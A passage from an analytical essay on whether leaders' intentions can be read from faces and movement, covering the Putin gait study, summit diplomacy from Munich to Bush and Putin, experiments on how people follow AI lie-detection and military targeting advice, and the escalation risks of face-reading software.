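The neurologists then searched for other Russian officials with the same walk and found four: Medvedev, the former defence ministers Anatoly Serdyukov and Sergei Ivanov, and a military commander, Anatoly Sidorov. According to a training manual from the KGB, the Soviet security service, operatives were to keep their weapon against the chest or in the right hand while moving. Araújo and colleagues suggested that some of the men still walked this way because of such training. Medvedev had no clear link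 to the military or the intelligence services, so they suggested that he was imitating Putin. Other officials had copied Putin's habit of wearing his watch on the right wrist.

Looking for other people with the same walk was a good idea. An early brain injury could explain why one man's arm barely swings, but it is hard to believe that five senior officials all had one. However, Medvedev and the others may have copied Putin. If they did, their walks are not evidence of how he acquired his, and he could still have had an injury. The best evidence for training is therefore Ivanov, who also served in the KGB, although he was a close colleague of Putin's and could have copied him too.

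The paper appeared in the BMJ's Christmas issue, which is known for light-hearted research, and it argues partly from the fact that cowboys in Westerns often walk with a reduced right arm swing. It does not prove what causes the gait. The neurologists examined none of the men in person. They looked for officials with a reduced right arm swing but did not report how many others they saw who swung both arms. To test whether KGB weapons training causes the gait, they would need to compare many former KGB officers with similar Russians who never trained with weapons, ideally without knowing who was in which group.

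More film of Putin walking through the Kremlin would do little to show which explanation is right, because they all predict the same stiff right arm.

| Possible cause of the reduced arm swing | Who discussed it | Evidence that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain injury in infancy or before birth | Connors, in the 2008 report | A brain scan and early medical records |
| Parkinson's disease | Araújo and colleagues, who thought it unlikely | Neurological examinations several years apart |
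| Weapons training | Araújo and colleagues | Film of Putin walking before he joined the KGB |
| Imitation of Putin, in Medvedev's case | Araújo and colleagues | Film of Medvedev before he worked with Putin |

Software that measured the angle of Putin's arm in every frame would need the same outside evidence to explain his walk. Even the right explanation would be of little use for predicting an invasion, because an injury from the 1950s or a habit from the 1970s would have affected his walk whether or not he was planning a war.

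## What diplomatic history shows about leaders judging each other in person

Connors's team had to judge Putin from film, but presidents and prime ministers meet each other, and many trust what they learn in person more than what they read in a file. They can also ask a question, watch the reaction and ask again, which no one studying a recording can do. Political scientists disagree about whether leaders should expect to learn anything about each other's intentions this way.

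### Why talk might be worthless

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon starts with the puzzle of why leaders sometimes fail to find a deal that both sides would prefer to war. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would cost each $20. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

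One of Fearon's explanations for war is that each state has private information, such as how much it would sacrifice to win, and a reason to exaggerate to get a better deal. If the opponent backed down whenever it heard a firm warning, every state would issue firm warnings whether it meant them or not, and the opponent would learn nothing from them. On 21 July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He was telling the truth, but the warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

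Fearon thinks that states convince each other mainly through acts that a bluffing state would have too much to lose by taking, such as mobilising troops or making a public threat that voters would punish the leader for abandoning. His reasoning also applies to faces. If a stern look won concessions, leaders would practise looking stern, so a face can be informative only to the extent that the leader cannot control it.

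In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, has a meaning that both sides understand, and a liar can send one as easily as an honest person. An index is something that observers believe is hard to fake and tied to a state's real intentions or abilities. A trembling hand might be one. Wong uses this distinction in *Emotions and the Communication of Intentions in Face-to-face Diplomacy* to argue that tone, gesture and expression help negotiators understand each other even though they have reasons to hide or feign emotion.

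But observers can be wrong about what an index is tied to. Jervis later said that people interpret the same behaviour differently because some of them "saw a certain correlation" and others did not. Most of the correlations psychologists have measured for faces are weak. As Kuroda objected, an index also becomes less useful once the person being observed knows about it.

Private talks can also be informative without anyone reading a face. *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020) discusses a book by Robert Trager, who argues that private words are credible when they carry a risk. In 1859 Austria rejected a compromise in which it would pull back from its border with Piedmont-Sardinia while the Piedmontese demobilised, and privately insisted that Piedmont act first. By giving up a deal within reach, Austria showed that it was prepared to fight for more, and the British ambassador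 in Austria lost all hope of a compromise. A leader who comes home from a summit with a better idea of the other side's intentions may have learned it from what the other side demanded and refused.

### Mirror neurons

Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, uses research on mirror neurons to argue that meetings do reveal intentions. Mirror neurons, discovered in monkeys in the 1990s, are brain cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another do the same thing. In a 2005 experiment, some of these cells responded differently to the same movement, grasping food, depending on whether the food would be eaten or put in a container. Holmes thinks that the human brain similarly simulates what another person is doing and feeling, so that people in the same room can sense each other's intentions without working them out.

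The monkeys' grasp was part of the act itself, as is reaching for a bottle to drink or pour. A handshake isn't part of breaking a treaty, so it is unclear what the other leader's brain would simulate to detect a plan to break one.

Scientists also doubt that mirror neurons explain even simple cases. The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok argued in 2009 that some patients with brain damage can no longer perform certain actions but still understand them when others perform them, which should be impossible if understanding required simulation. In a 2022 review, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur concluded that the brain areas involved help people distinguish types of grip but play no direct part in inferring intentions. And if a president convincingly fakes warmth, a visitor who simulates what he sees may feel that warmth himself and miss the pretence.

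According to de Posch's (2018) review of his book *Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, Holmes thinks the success of a meeting depends on empathy, familiarity and earlier beliefs, and that narcissists read other people poorly. He also emphasises specific intentions, such as what a leader wants from the current negotiation, which are probably easier to convey than a long-term plan. His central claim is that people can judge intentions with more certainty than bargaining models predict. But Fearon's model predicts that talk conveys no information when it has no consequences for the speaker, so even laboratory judges of lies, who do barely better than guessing, exceed its prediction.

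Even if Holmes is right, his theory gives little support to reading leaders from film. His later paper with Wheeler, *Social bonding in diplomacy* (2019), lists four conditions for a positive bond between leaders: they are physically together, outsiders are kept out, they focus on the same thing, and they share a mood. Under the second condition, a program that analyses a broadcast counts as an outsider.

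### Influence and accuracy

Leaders act on their personal impressions of each other. In *The Personal Touch*, Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012) examined how Neville Chamberlain judged Germany in the late 1930s and how Ronald Reagan judged the Soviet Union in the late 1980s. They found that both men treated their impressions of the other leader as evidence of his sincerity.

Yarhi-Milo extended this work in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare political leaders with their own intelligence agencies. American agencies inferred Soviet intentions mostly from Soviet weapons. Political leaders paid more attention to behaviour and to vivid information, which is personal, concrete and emotionally involving. A conversation with Mikhail Gorbachev is easier to remember than a table of missile numbers, and people tend to give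 more weight to what they have seen for themselves.

This is good evidence that meetings influence leaders, but it does not show that leaders judge each other accurately. Yarhi-Milo deliberately does not address whether they do, because that would require establishing what German and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions were.

A leader's impression of another can influence decisions even when it is wrong. After meeting the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961, John F. Kennedy admitted that Khrushchev "just beat the hell out of me". Holmes and Wheeler say the two men learned where they disagreed, but they also see strong evidence that Khrushchev's dominance at the summit encouraged him to put nuclear missiles in Cuba the next year. If Khrushchev concluded that Kennedy would accept the missiles, he was wrong. Kennedy blockaded the island, and Khrushchev had to remove them.

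### Chamberlain and Hitler, 1938

In September 1938 Adolf Hitler was threatening to seize the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, flew to Germany three times that month, and at Munich he agreed to let Hitler have the Sudetenland.

After first meeting Hitler, Chamberlain wrote to his sister Ida about "the hardness and ruthlessness I thought I saw in his face", but added that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. After another visit, he wrote to his other sister, Hilda, that Hitler's appearance and manner suggested that "the storm signals were up", but that Hitler had also given him the double handshake he kept for special friends, according to a book extract published by Scroll.in. Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity in Hitler, and that Hitler knew what he wanted and would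 not tolerate opposition beyond a certain point.

Chamberlain's impression of Hitler was partly correct. Hitler was determined to have the Sudetenland and was willing to use force, but he had been saying so publicly, so Chamberlain probably didn't need to meet him to know it. Chamberlain did rely on his impression when he judged that Hitler would keep his word, and he was wrong. German troops occupied Prague less than six months after Munich.

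Other British observers had reached a more pessimistic view of Hitler years earlier, mostly from different evidence. Yarhi-Milo writes that Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to change the borders of eastern Europe. Vansittart relied on Hitler's writings, German speeches and broadcasts, and the militarisation of German society, and urged his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves". When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, decided that Germany could not be trusted to keep its commitments. Eden had met Hitler, so a meeting did not fool everyone permanently. Winston Churchill, the best-known critic of Chamberlain's policy, never met Hitler.

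Vansittart may have been right about Hitler because he already had a more hostile view of Germany than his colleagues in 1933, not because he was a better judge of people. Someone who always expects the worst will misjudge a leader who wants peace.

Chamberlain's earlier beliefs mattered too. In March 1938, after Germany had annexed Austria, he said that seizing the whole of Czechoslovakia would not fit Hitler's policy. He had not yet met Hitler, so their later meetings cannot have caused this error, though they may have made him more confident in it.

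Hall and Yarhi-Milo use Chamberlain at Munich as an example of a leader who relied on his impressions. Holmes, in de Posch's account, draws almost the opposite lesson, that Chamberlain correctly sensed Hitler's ruthlessness but set this intuition aside because he was narcissistic and wanted to believe in peace. Chamberlain's letter to Ida records impressions that Hitler was ruthless and that he was reliable, and we can call the first intuition and the second wishful thinking only because we know what happened later. Almost any leader who misjudges someone will have had a moment of doubt, so Holmes could explain nearly every failure in this way. His theory would be easier to test if he first measured leaders' empathy and narcissism, then predicted which of them would judge well.

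### Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985 to 1988

The strongest historical case for leaders reading each other accurately is Reagan's judgement of Gorbachev. They met at four summits, in Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington and Moscow, and held long private talks. By May 1988 Reagan was calling Gorbachev "very sincere" about his reforms and agreeing that he was a real friend. He repeatedly cited his impressions from their meetings as a reason to think that Gorbachev wanted to reduce tensions.

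Reagan changed his view of Soviet intentions before American intelligence agencies did. According to Yarhi-Milo, their estimates described Gorbachev's proposals as tactical throughout 1987 and 1988, and the agencies did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until late 1987, had shared Reagan's suspicion of the Soviet Union and never changed his mind. He also had much less contact with Soviet leaders than Reagan did.

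The timing, however, does not fit the idea that Reagan saw Gorbachev's intentions in his face. In December 1985, a month after the Geneva summit, Reagan still said that Gorbachev was committed to traditional Soviet goals. He continued to regard the Soviet Union as expansionist until mid-1987, after two summits. Public events persuaded him and his secretary of state, George Shultz, in 1988, when Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections and an independent judiciary.

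Gorbachev's plans may well have become more radical between 1985 and 1988, leaving less for Reagan to detect at first. That could be a defense of face-to-face diplomacy, but it also makes the case harder to use, because nobody can say what someone who read him accurately should have seen in Geneva.

The meetings helped Reagan judge Gorbachev by letting him make requests and then watch what happened. He gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and by late 1987 some of them were receiving exit permits. Reagan counted these among the "real deeds" he was seeing from Moscow. He could see the result of each request within months, which made the requests a much better test of Gorbachev's sincerity than his expressions or manner at the table.

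Shultz's relationship with Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, is a clearer example of useful trust. In September 1987 Shevardnadze told him privately that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year, and Shultz believed him. Gorbachev announced the withdrawal the following February. The last troops left later than Shevardnadze had said, but he had told the truth about the decision, which the CIA had not foreseen. In Fearon's model, a private assurance like this should have been worthless. But the information was in Shevardnadze's words, and Shultz may have believed them as much because of how Shevardnadze had behaved over two years, or because the war was going badly, as because of how he looked when he said them.

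Holmes also discusses George H. W. Bush, who at first avoided meeting Gorbachev in 1989 because he expected to learn more from other evidence. After they met in Malta that December, Bush pushed for a united Germany within NATO. Holmes credits the meeting with much of Bush's change in approach, but the Berlin Wall had fallen a few weeks earlier.

### Baker and Aziz in Geneva, January 1991

On 9 January 1991 James Baker, the American secretary of state, met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in a last attempt to get Iraq to leave Kuwait without a war. Frontline's *Voices in the Storm* presents what both men and two of Baker's aides recalled five years later.

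Baker handed Aziz a letter from the first President Bush to Saddam Hussein, and Aziz spent 10 to 15 minutes reading a copy. John Kelly, one of the aides, remembered that Aziz's hands trembled slightly as he held it and that a little sweat ran down his temple. Baker said several aides thought they saw Aziz's hands tremble, but in his account this came later, after he told Aziz that, as the only Iraqi at the table who had read the letter, Aziz was taking on a heavy burden. Aziz remembered answering Baker's threats in a "very cool" way.

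Even if Aziz's hands did tremble, he may have been afraid of war or of taking such a letter to Saddam. Neither fear would show whether Iraq planned to withdraw. He refused to take the letter and left without offering any concession. Afterward, Baker expected war because he had heard no flexibility in six hours of talks, and Aziz expected it because he thought the United States or Israel would attack no matter what Iraq did.

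Writers on cross-cultural communication often tell a different story about the meeting. In the version the psychologist Harry Triandis used in his 2000 article *Culture and Conflict*, Saddam's half-brother sat next to Aziz and reported to Baghdad by telephone. Baker said clearly that the United States would attack, but he said it calmly, and the half-brother told Saddam that the Americans were weak and would not fight. Triandis wanted to show that the Iraqis paid more attention to how Baker spoke than to what he said.

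Triandis was not in the room, and the story's first-hand source has not been traced. A record of the call, or testimony from someone who heard it, would be much better evidence. None of the four participants Frontline interviewed mentions the story in those interviews. That does not refute it, since the Americans would not have heard the call, and one delegate could have disagreed with Aziz about the danger of war. But the story is a suspiciously neat anecdote, and nobody should treat it as evidence of how Iraq decided to stay in Kuwait.

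The misreading it describes is at least possible, because the Americans had planned part of Baker's manner. Bob Kimmitt, the other aide, recalled that they had agreed in advance on a businesslike handshake before getting straight to work. An Iraqi who had never negotiated with Baker could not easily tell whether this was restraint, indifference or his normal behaviour.

Baker also showed anger later that year in a negotiation with Hafez al-Assad, the Syrian president, according to Baker's memoir, which Wong quotes. A Syrian minister warned Assad in Arabic that Baker was really angry. Assad seemed puzzled and asked why, since they were only negotiating. The minister had recognised the emotion, but Assad still needed to know what had caused it and whether Baker would walk out.

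### Bush and Putin, 2001

George W. Bush first met Vladimir Putin in Slovenia on 16 June 2001. A reporter at their press conference asked Bush whether Americans could trust Putin. Bush said yes, explaining that he had looked Putin in the eye, found him straightforward and trustworthy, and "was able to get a sense of his soul".

In 2001, George W. Bush said he had looked Vladimir Putin in the eye and found him trustworthy. Russia's invasions of Georgia in 2008 and later Ukraine do not prove that Bush misread Putin at that meeting, though people now quote the remark as an obvious mistake. Bush did not say how long his judgment would hold, and a few months later Putin helped him by accepting American bases in Central Asia for the war in Afghanistan. Nobody has shown that Putin was already planning in 2001 to invade Georgia, and if he formed the plan later, Bush could not have detected it when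 they met.

The remark may not even be a good record of what Bush thought. He was standing beside Putin, whose cooperation he wanted, and could hardly have told the reporter that he did not trust him. Bush does describe a favourable impression in his memoir *Decision Points*, but much of it came from a conversation. He had asked about a cross that Putin's mother had given him, and Putin told him that after his country house burned down, a worker had found the cross in the ashes. Bush, a devout Christian, was moved by the story, and might have been just as moved if he had read it in a transcript.

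Senator John McCain liked to say that when he looked into Putin's eyes, he saw three letters: a K, a G and a B. He was joking, but later events have supported his reading more than Bush's, and he based it on Putin's publicly known KGB career. The Pentagon-funded study of Putin's movements did not establish whether Bush or McCain had read him correctly.

### Why famous meetings are a poor sample

Historians choose meetings for their dramatic results, such as the disaster that followed Munich and the success of Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev. Meetings after which little happened rarely become case studies, so we cannot use the share of famous judgements that were right to estimate how often leaders judge each other correctly.

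Suppose that leaders hold 1,000 first meetings, and 900 of the people they meet later keep their most important promise. The leaders have no skill at judging people and trust 80 per cent of them at random. They will correctly trust 720 people and correctly distrust 20, so they will be right 74 per cent of the time and may think they are good judges of character. They will also trust 80 people who betray them. If historians then write about ten of these betrayals and ten of the successes, the leaders will appear to be right half the time. Neither percentage measures how well they judge people.

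Wrongly distrusting someone is especially hard to study. The leaders in the example would also distrust 180 people who would have kept their promises. In real diplomacy, many such meetings would end without an agreement, and nobody would learn that the other side had been sincere.

Knowing how events turned out also changes which details seem important. Because Hitler went on to take Prague, the "storm signals" look like the warning Chamberlain should have heeded. If Hitler had stopped at the Sudetenland, people would quote the same letter for its double handshake. Memoirs have this problem too, as do the Frontline interviews, which took place when everyone knew the Geneva talks had failed.

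Finally, the leaders in these cases never judged a face by itself. They also heard words, knew about troop movements and arrived with opinions. To isolate what they learned from seeing each other, historians would need to compare their judgements with those of equally well-informed colleagues who had only read the transcript. Yarhi-Milo's comparison of leaders with intelligence agencies comes closest, but the agencies also differed from the leaders in training, sources and habits.

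A more systematic sample would help with some of this. Trager studied famous crises but also drew data from confidential British diplomatic correspondence between 1855 and 1914. In the roundtable on his book, Anne Sartori warns that diplomats may have written partly to impress their superiors. Todd Hall points out that researchers can only count the signs that somebody wrote down, a problem that matters even more for faces. If an ambassador's smile made a minister more trusting without the minister noticing, the smile would not be in the data.

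## Experiments on how people act on machine judgements, and the risk of escalation

Chamberlain and Reagan gave great weight to their own impressions of other leaders. The weight people give to a program's judgement is easier to study, because researchers can randomly choose who sees it. The closest experiments used written statements, pictures of aircraft, military targets and a game show rather than film of leaders, but they give some idea of when people follow a machine and when they overrule it.

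### Accusing someone of lying

The largest of the experiments on lie detection used text. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) collected a true and a false statement about weekend plans from each of 768 people, so the lies were about intentions, though harmless ones. The researchers trained a language model on the statements, and it classified 67 per cent of new ones correctly. It caught 81 per cent of the lies but wrongly flagged 47 per cent of the true statements.

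Another 2,040 people then each read one statement and judged whether it was true. They knew half the statements were lies. A correct answer earned them 50 pence, and an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. One group had no help, a second saw the algorithm's prediction automatically, and a third could buy it for 5 pence.

| Readers | Accused the writer | Accused when the algorithm predicted a lie | Accused when it predicted the truth | Judged correctly |
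|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had no algorithm | 19% | – | – | 46% |
| Saw the prediction automatically | 30% | 40% | 13% | 56% |
| Bought the prediction | 58% | 85% | 6% | 58% |

Only 31 per cent of the third group bought the prediction, but those who did nearly always followed it. Members of a fourth group could also ask for the prediction, but the researchers never gave it to them. Those who asked made accusations 28 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The buyers were therefore probably not much more inclined to accuse people before they saw the prediction. They may have followed it because they trusted the algorithm more, since people who thought it better than the average human were more likely to ask for the prediction.

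Like the buyers in the experiment, a ministry that commissions software to read foreign leaders has chosen to see its predictions. The figure of 85 per cent for buyers may therefore be a better guide to the ministry's behaviour than the 40 per cent for people who saw the prediction automatically. A ministry has far more to lose from a false accusation than a volunteer does. However, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) notes that the volunteers did not know how accurate the algorithm was, and a minister who receives only a flag may not know either.

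People resist accusations even from a machine they know to be accurate. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, together with verdicts from a fictitious AI. The researchers told some participants that the AI was right 89 per cent of the time and others 54 per cent, and its verdicts were in fact that accurate. Participants then gave their own judgement on a 100-point scale from lie to truth. They moved an average of 19 points towards truth when the AI called a statement a lie, but only 5 points towards lie when it called a statement true.

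This reluctance made their judgements worse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people with the accurate AI scored 0.76, while the AI alone scored 0.90. With the inaccurate AI they scored 0.57, about the same as the AI's own 0.54. Loconte and colleagues also found that people departed further from the AI's verdict when it was more confident. Part of that effect may come from the scale used for the verdicts, because people can depart from a verdict at the end of that scale in only one direction.

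Only one of these experiments used film of people. On the British game show *Golden Balls*, two finalists talk, and then each secretly decides whether to share the prize money or try to take all of it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, showed people the conversations and asked them to predict the choices. The viewers had limited success, and algorithms did significantly better. Viewers relied significantly more on an algorithm's flag when they saw it before the video than after.

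This is encouraging for prediction from film, but a finalist has only two options and chooses within minutes, in the same studio as every other finalist. The result about timing probably matters more for governments, because an analyst who sees the score first may watch the film looking for reasons to agree with it.

### Soldiers and cadets

Military research distinguishes automation bias, relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, from algorithm aversion, rejecting its advice when following it would be better. Both can be deadly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries killed three people. The automated identification system failed, and established practice favoured the automatic settings. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human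 in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those who knew somewhat more and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Some of the advice was correct, so these figures measure reliance rather than error. They suggest that a minister who has read a little about AI could be easier to persuade than one who has read nothing.

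Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how well each person did in practice rounds. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the two surveys took place three years apart and the cadets had volunteered.

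The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials, a figure that probably exaggerates their aversion. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of these included AI advice, which makes about 519 trials in all. The published total is 516, so it seems to include trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

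Aversion is clearer in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) adds that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and that the team found no automation bias.

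Participants in an experiment know that nobody will die and researchers are watching them. Some press reports from the war in Gaza described operators approving an AI system's targets within seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. The finding about detailed information is also less reassuring for face reading than for targeting. An officer can compare a list of intercepted calls with other intelligence, but a program's explanation that a president "appeared evasive" only restates its judgement.

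More senior officers have said what would make them trust AI, though their answers are weaker evidence than how they actually use it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in an imaginary war. On a scale from 0 to 1, their trust averaged 0.59 for moderately precise systems and 0.70 for the most precise. They also trusted AI more for intelligence collection than for strikes, and more when there was some human control. It is sensible to trust a more precise system more, but such officers could easily be misled by a high accuracy figure from laboratory tests if that figure does not hold for leaders.

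Others may ignore the machine altogether. The Australian Army Research Centre describes an experiment that realistically simulated decisions about lethal force. The findings suggest that people sometimes give an AI tool's data no weight. From these experiments, it is hard to predict whether a particular official would trust a program too much or too little. It probably depends on who asked for the score, when it arrived and what the official stood to lose by following it.

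### What a flag is worth

Suppose that leaders make 1,000 reassuring statements, such as promises not to attack a neighbour, and 20 precede an attack. A detector that correctly identifies 75 per cent of lies and 75 per cent of truths would flag 15 of the 20 and 245 of the other 980. That accuracy is slightly higher than the best lie-detection program has achieved on unfamiliar material. The table compares the detector with human judges, who identified 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths in laboratory studies. The comparison overstates how well both would do, because it treats every statement before an attack as a lie, when some leaders decide to attack only later.

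| | Detector | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Flags before an attack, out of 20 | 15 | about 9 |
| False alarms, out of 980 | 245 | about 382 |
| Chance of attack after a flag | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| Chance of attack without a flag | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| False alarms for each correct flag | 16 | 41 |
| Harmless statements for each attack, among those not flagged | 147 | 56 |

A flag from the detector raises the probability that a leader is about to attack from 2 to about 6 per cent, so roughly 94 per cent of the leaders it flags are not. A flag from the human judges hardly changes the probability. The algorithm that von Schenk and colleagues built would do only a little better than the judges, with 3.4 per cent of its flags correct. Their volunteers knew that half of the statements were lies, so they had a much better reason to follow the algorithm than a minister would.

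A government might still want to act on a 6 per cent chance if the attack would be terrible enough. If it responds to every flag, it makes 245 mistaken responses and 15 useful ones, or about 16 mistakes for each success. This is worthwhile only if a missed attack does over 16 times as much harm as a mistaken response. But if a missed attack does over 147 times as much harm, the government should respond to every reassuring statement, flagged or not, because one in every 148 unflagged statements also precedes an attack. The detector therefore changes the right decision only when a missed attack is between 16 and 147 times as harmful as a mistaken response. For human judges the range is 41 to 56, so their opinion would rarely change the decision.

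These thresholds assume that responding prevents all the harm of a surprise attack. If it prevents only half, the lower threshold doubles to about 33. A mistaken response can also start a war. If more than about 6 per cent of the 245 mistaken responses did so, acting on the flags would cause more wars than the 15 attacks it could prevent.

The usefulness of a flag therefore depends heavily on the response being considered. Calling up reserves is expensive and alarming, so a flag alone could rarely justify it. A telephone call to the other capital takes so little effort that it may be worth making without any flag. The detector would be most useful for allocating scarce resources, for instance by helping an agency with few satellites decide which border to photograph first.

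### How a reading could make a crisis worse

Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that software advising military commanders can introduce errors, bias and escalation risks. A program that reads leaders' faces and body language would be software of this kind. No such program is publicly known to have contributed to a war, so the dangers below are partly conjecture, though governments have made similar mistakes without one.

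The most direct danger is a false alarm. Suppose software wrongly flags a prime minister's promise of peace as deceptive, and a neighbouring country mobilises. Her generals see the troops but don't know about the software's judgement, so they mobilise too. She now looks tense and her army is moving, so the original reading seems correct. The later steps have a precedent in July 1914, when Russia's mobilisation against Austria-Hungary helped bring Germany into the war. Facial expressions did not prompt the mobilisations of 1914, however, and a false alarm from software remains only a possibility.

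Automation would also produce many more alarms. Shereshevsky makes this point about targeting, where human analysts might identify 100 targets in a year and an AI system 50 in a day. A program with a specificity of 75 per cent that scored 100 appearances a year by each of 200 leaders would produce about 5,000 false alarms annually. No agency could investigate them all properly, and staff might mainly pursue the ones that fitted what they already feared.

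Chamberlain was falsely reassured when he believed that Hitler would keep his word. A program could make the same mistake, since even the detector in the example misses 5 of 20 attacks. The experiment by von Schenk and colleagues suggests that a favourable verdict would often only confirm what people already thought. Readers who were automatically shown a prediction of truth accepted it 87 per cent of the time, but readers without an algorithm already believed 81 per cent of all statements. The risk is greater where officials start out suspicious and a low score leads them to stand forces down or stop watching a border.

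A score could also deter analysts from voicing disagreement. "Deception: 82 per cent" looks more exact than an analyst's opinion that the president is probably bluffing, even if the opinion rests on better evidence. Most people in the experiments were quite willing to overrule a machine, but they did not answer to a superior who had paid for it. Kahn and colleagues note that military procedures could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the organisation would be at fault rather than the operator's psychology.

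Analysts have come under pressure before, though not from machine scores. Engelsberg Ideas' *An attack on US intelligence* reports that Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, dismissed the top officials of the National Intelligence Council. Evidence suggests she did so because they refused to alter an assessment.

Leaders might also change their manner to influence the machine's judgement. Diplomats have long done this for human observers, as Baker's team did when it planned his handshake in Geneva. A president or central-bank governor who expected software to analyse him could practise looking calm, and a president who wanted his threats to work could practise looking furious. This problem is plausible but not established, and the record of Fed chairs shows little sign that they control their expressions so closely. However, a leader planning a surprise attack would have a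 much stronger reason to try.

Someone could alter the video instead. Ng's experiment with Fed chairs showed that putting another face on the same movements changes the emotion scores. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. It was aimed at people and was not very convincing. But a video made to deceive software might not look suspicious to a human viewer, because very small changes to an image can make a program misclassify it. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) published a warning that people who handle sensitive information must learn to tell genuine images from generated or modified ones.

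A state broadcaster may be able to mislead analysts without faking footage, by choosing which minutes of a meeting to release. For some leaders, much of the film comes only from such broadcasters. An analyst could detect every altered frame and still have a misleading sample of how the leader behaved.

Finally, a government that already wanted to act could publish a score as a pretext. No government is known to have done this with a face reading, but Engelsberg Ideas describes the use of intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a particularly destructive example of politicisation, or manipulating estimates to reflect policy preferences. A published score of "hostile intent" would be harder to disprove than the claims about weapons in Iraq, because inspectors could search for weapons but not for an intention.

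It would also be easy to obtain. Suppose a government runs a harmless statement through five programs, each with a specificity of 75 per cent, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 per cent. The government could then publish that result and withhold the other four.

### The case for using a weak signal

A reading nearly useless alone may be useful alongside other evidence. Suppose satellite photographs and intercepted orders already suggest a 30 per cent chance of attack, or odds of 3 to 7. A detector with 75 per cent sensitivity and specificity is three times as likely to flag a statement made before an attack as a harmless statement. A flag therefore multiplies the odds by three, to 9 to 7, which is a 56 per cent chance. If the detector raises no flag, the odds fall to 1 to 7, or 12.5 per cent. Either result could reasonably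 change what a government does, and the absence of a flag might persuade it to wait for another day of talks.

This calculation works only if the detector adds information that the other evidence does not. The troop movements that worry the analysts may also make an innocent leader look strained, since he too can see that war is possible. The program would then be detecting strain caused by events the analysts had already taken into account, and the true chance of attack would be lower than 56 per cent.

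The other argument for machine readings is that leaders will judge faces with or without software. A president who relies on his own judgement may be no more accurate than the people in laboratory experiments, and is probably more confident. In the study by von Schenk and colleagues, readers who saw the algorithm's prediction automatically were more accurate than those without it. Researchers can also measure a program's errors on thousands of cases and correct some of them, which nobody could do for Bush's impression that he had a sense of Putin's soul. A program that compared a foreign leader's scowl with 20 years of film might calm an alarmed president by showing that the scowl is that leader's usual expression.

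The point about human overconfidence is fair, but the president could use both the program and his own impression. He could rely on the score when it agreed with him and dismiss it when it did not, which would make him more confident but no more accurate. The benefit also depends on the 75 per cent figures holding for heads of government, which no published test has shown. If the program did only as well as the human judges, its flag would raise the estimated chance of attack from 30 per cent to 34 per cent.

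## What validation should require, and what the rules say now

To show whether face-reading software works on heads of government, a test would mostly have to avoid mistakes that earlier projects made. Few of its requirements are technically difficult, but finding enough confirmed cases would be hard.

### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

The test has to start with an outcome that two people would independently score the same way, and a deadline for it. For example, "the president will order troops across the northern border by 31 March" can be scored as right or wrong, but "the president has hostile intentions" is too vague.

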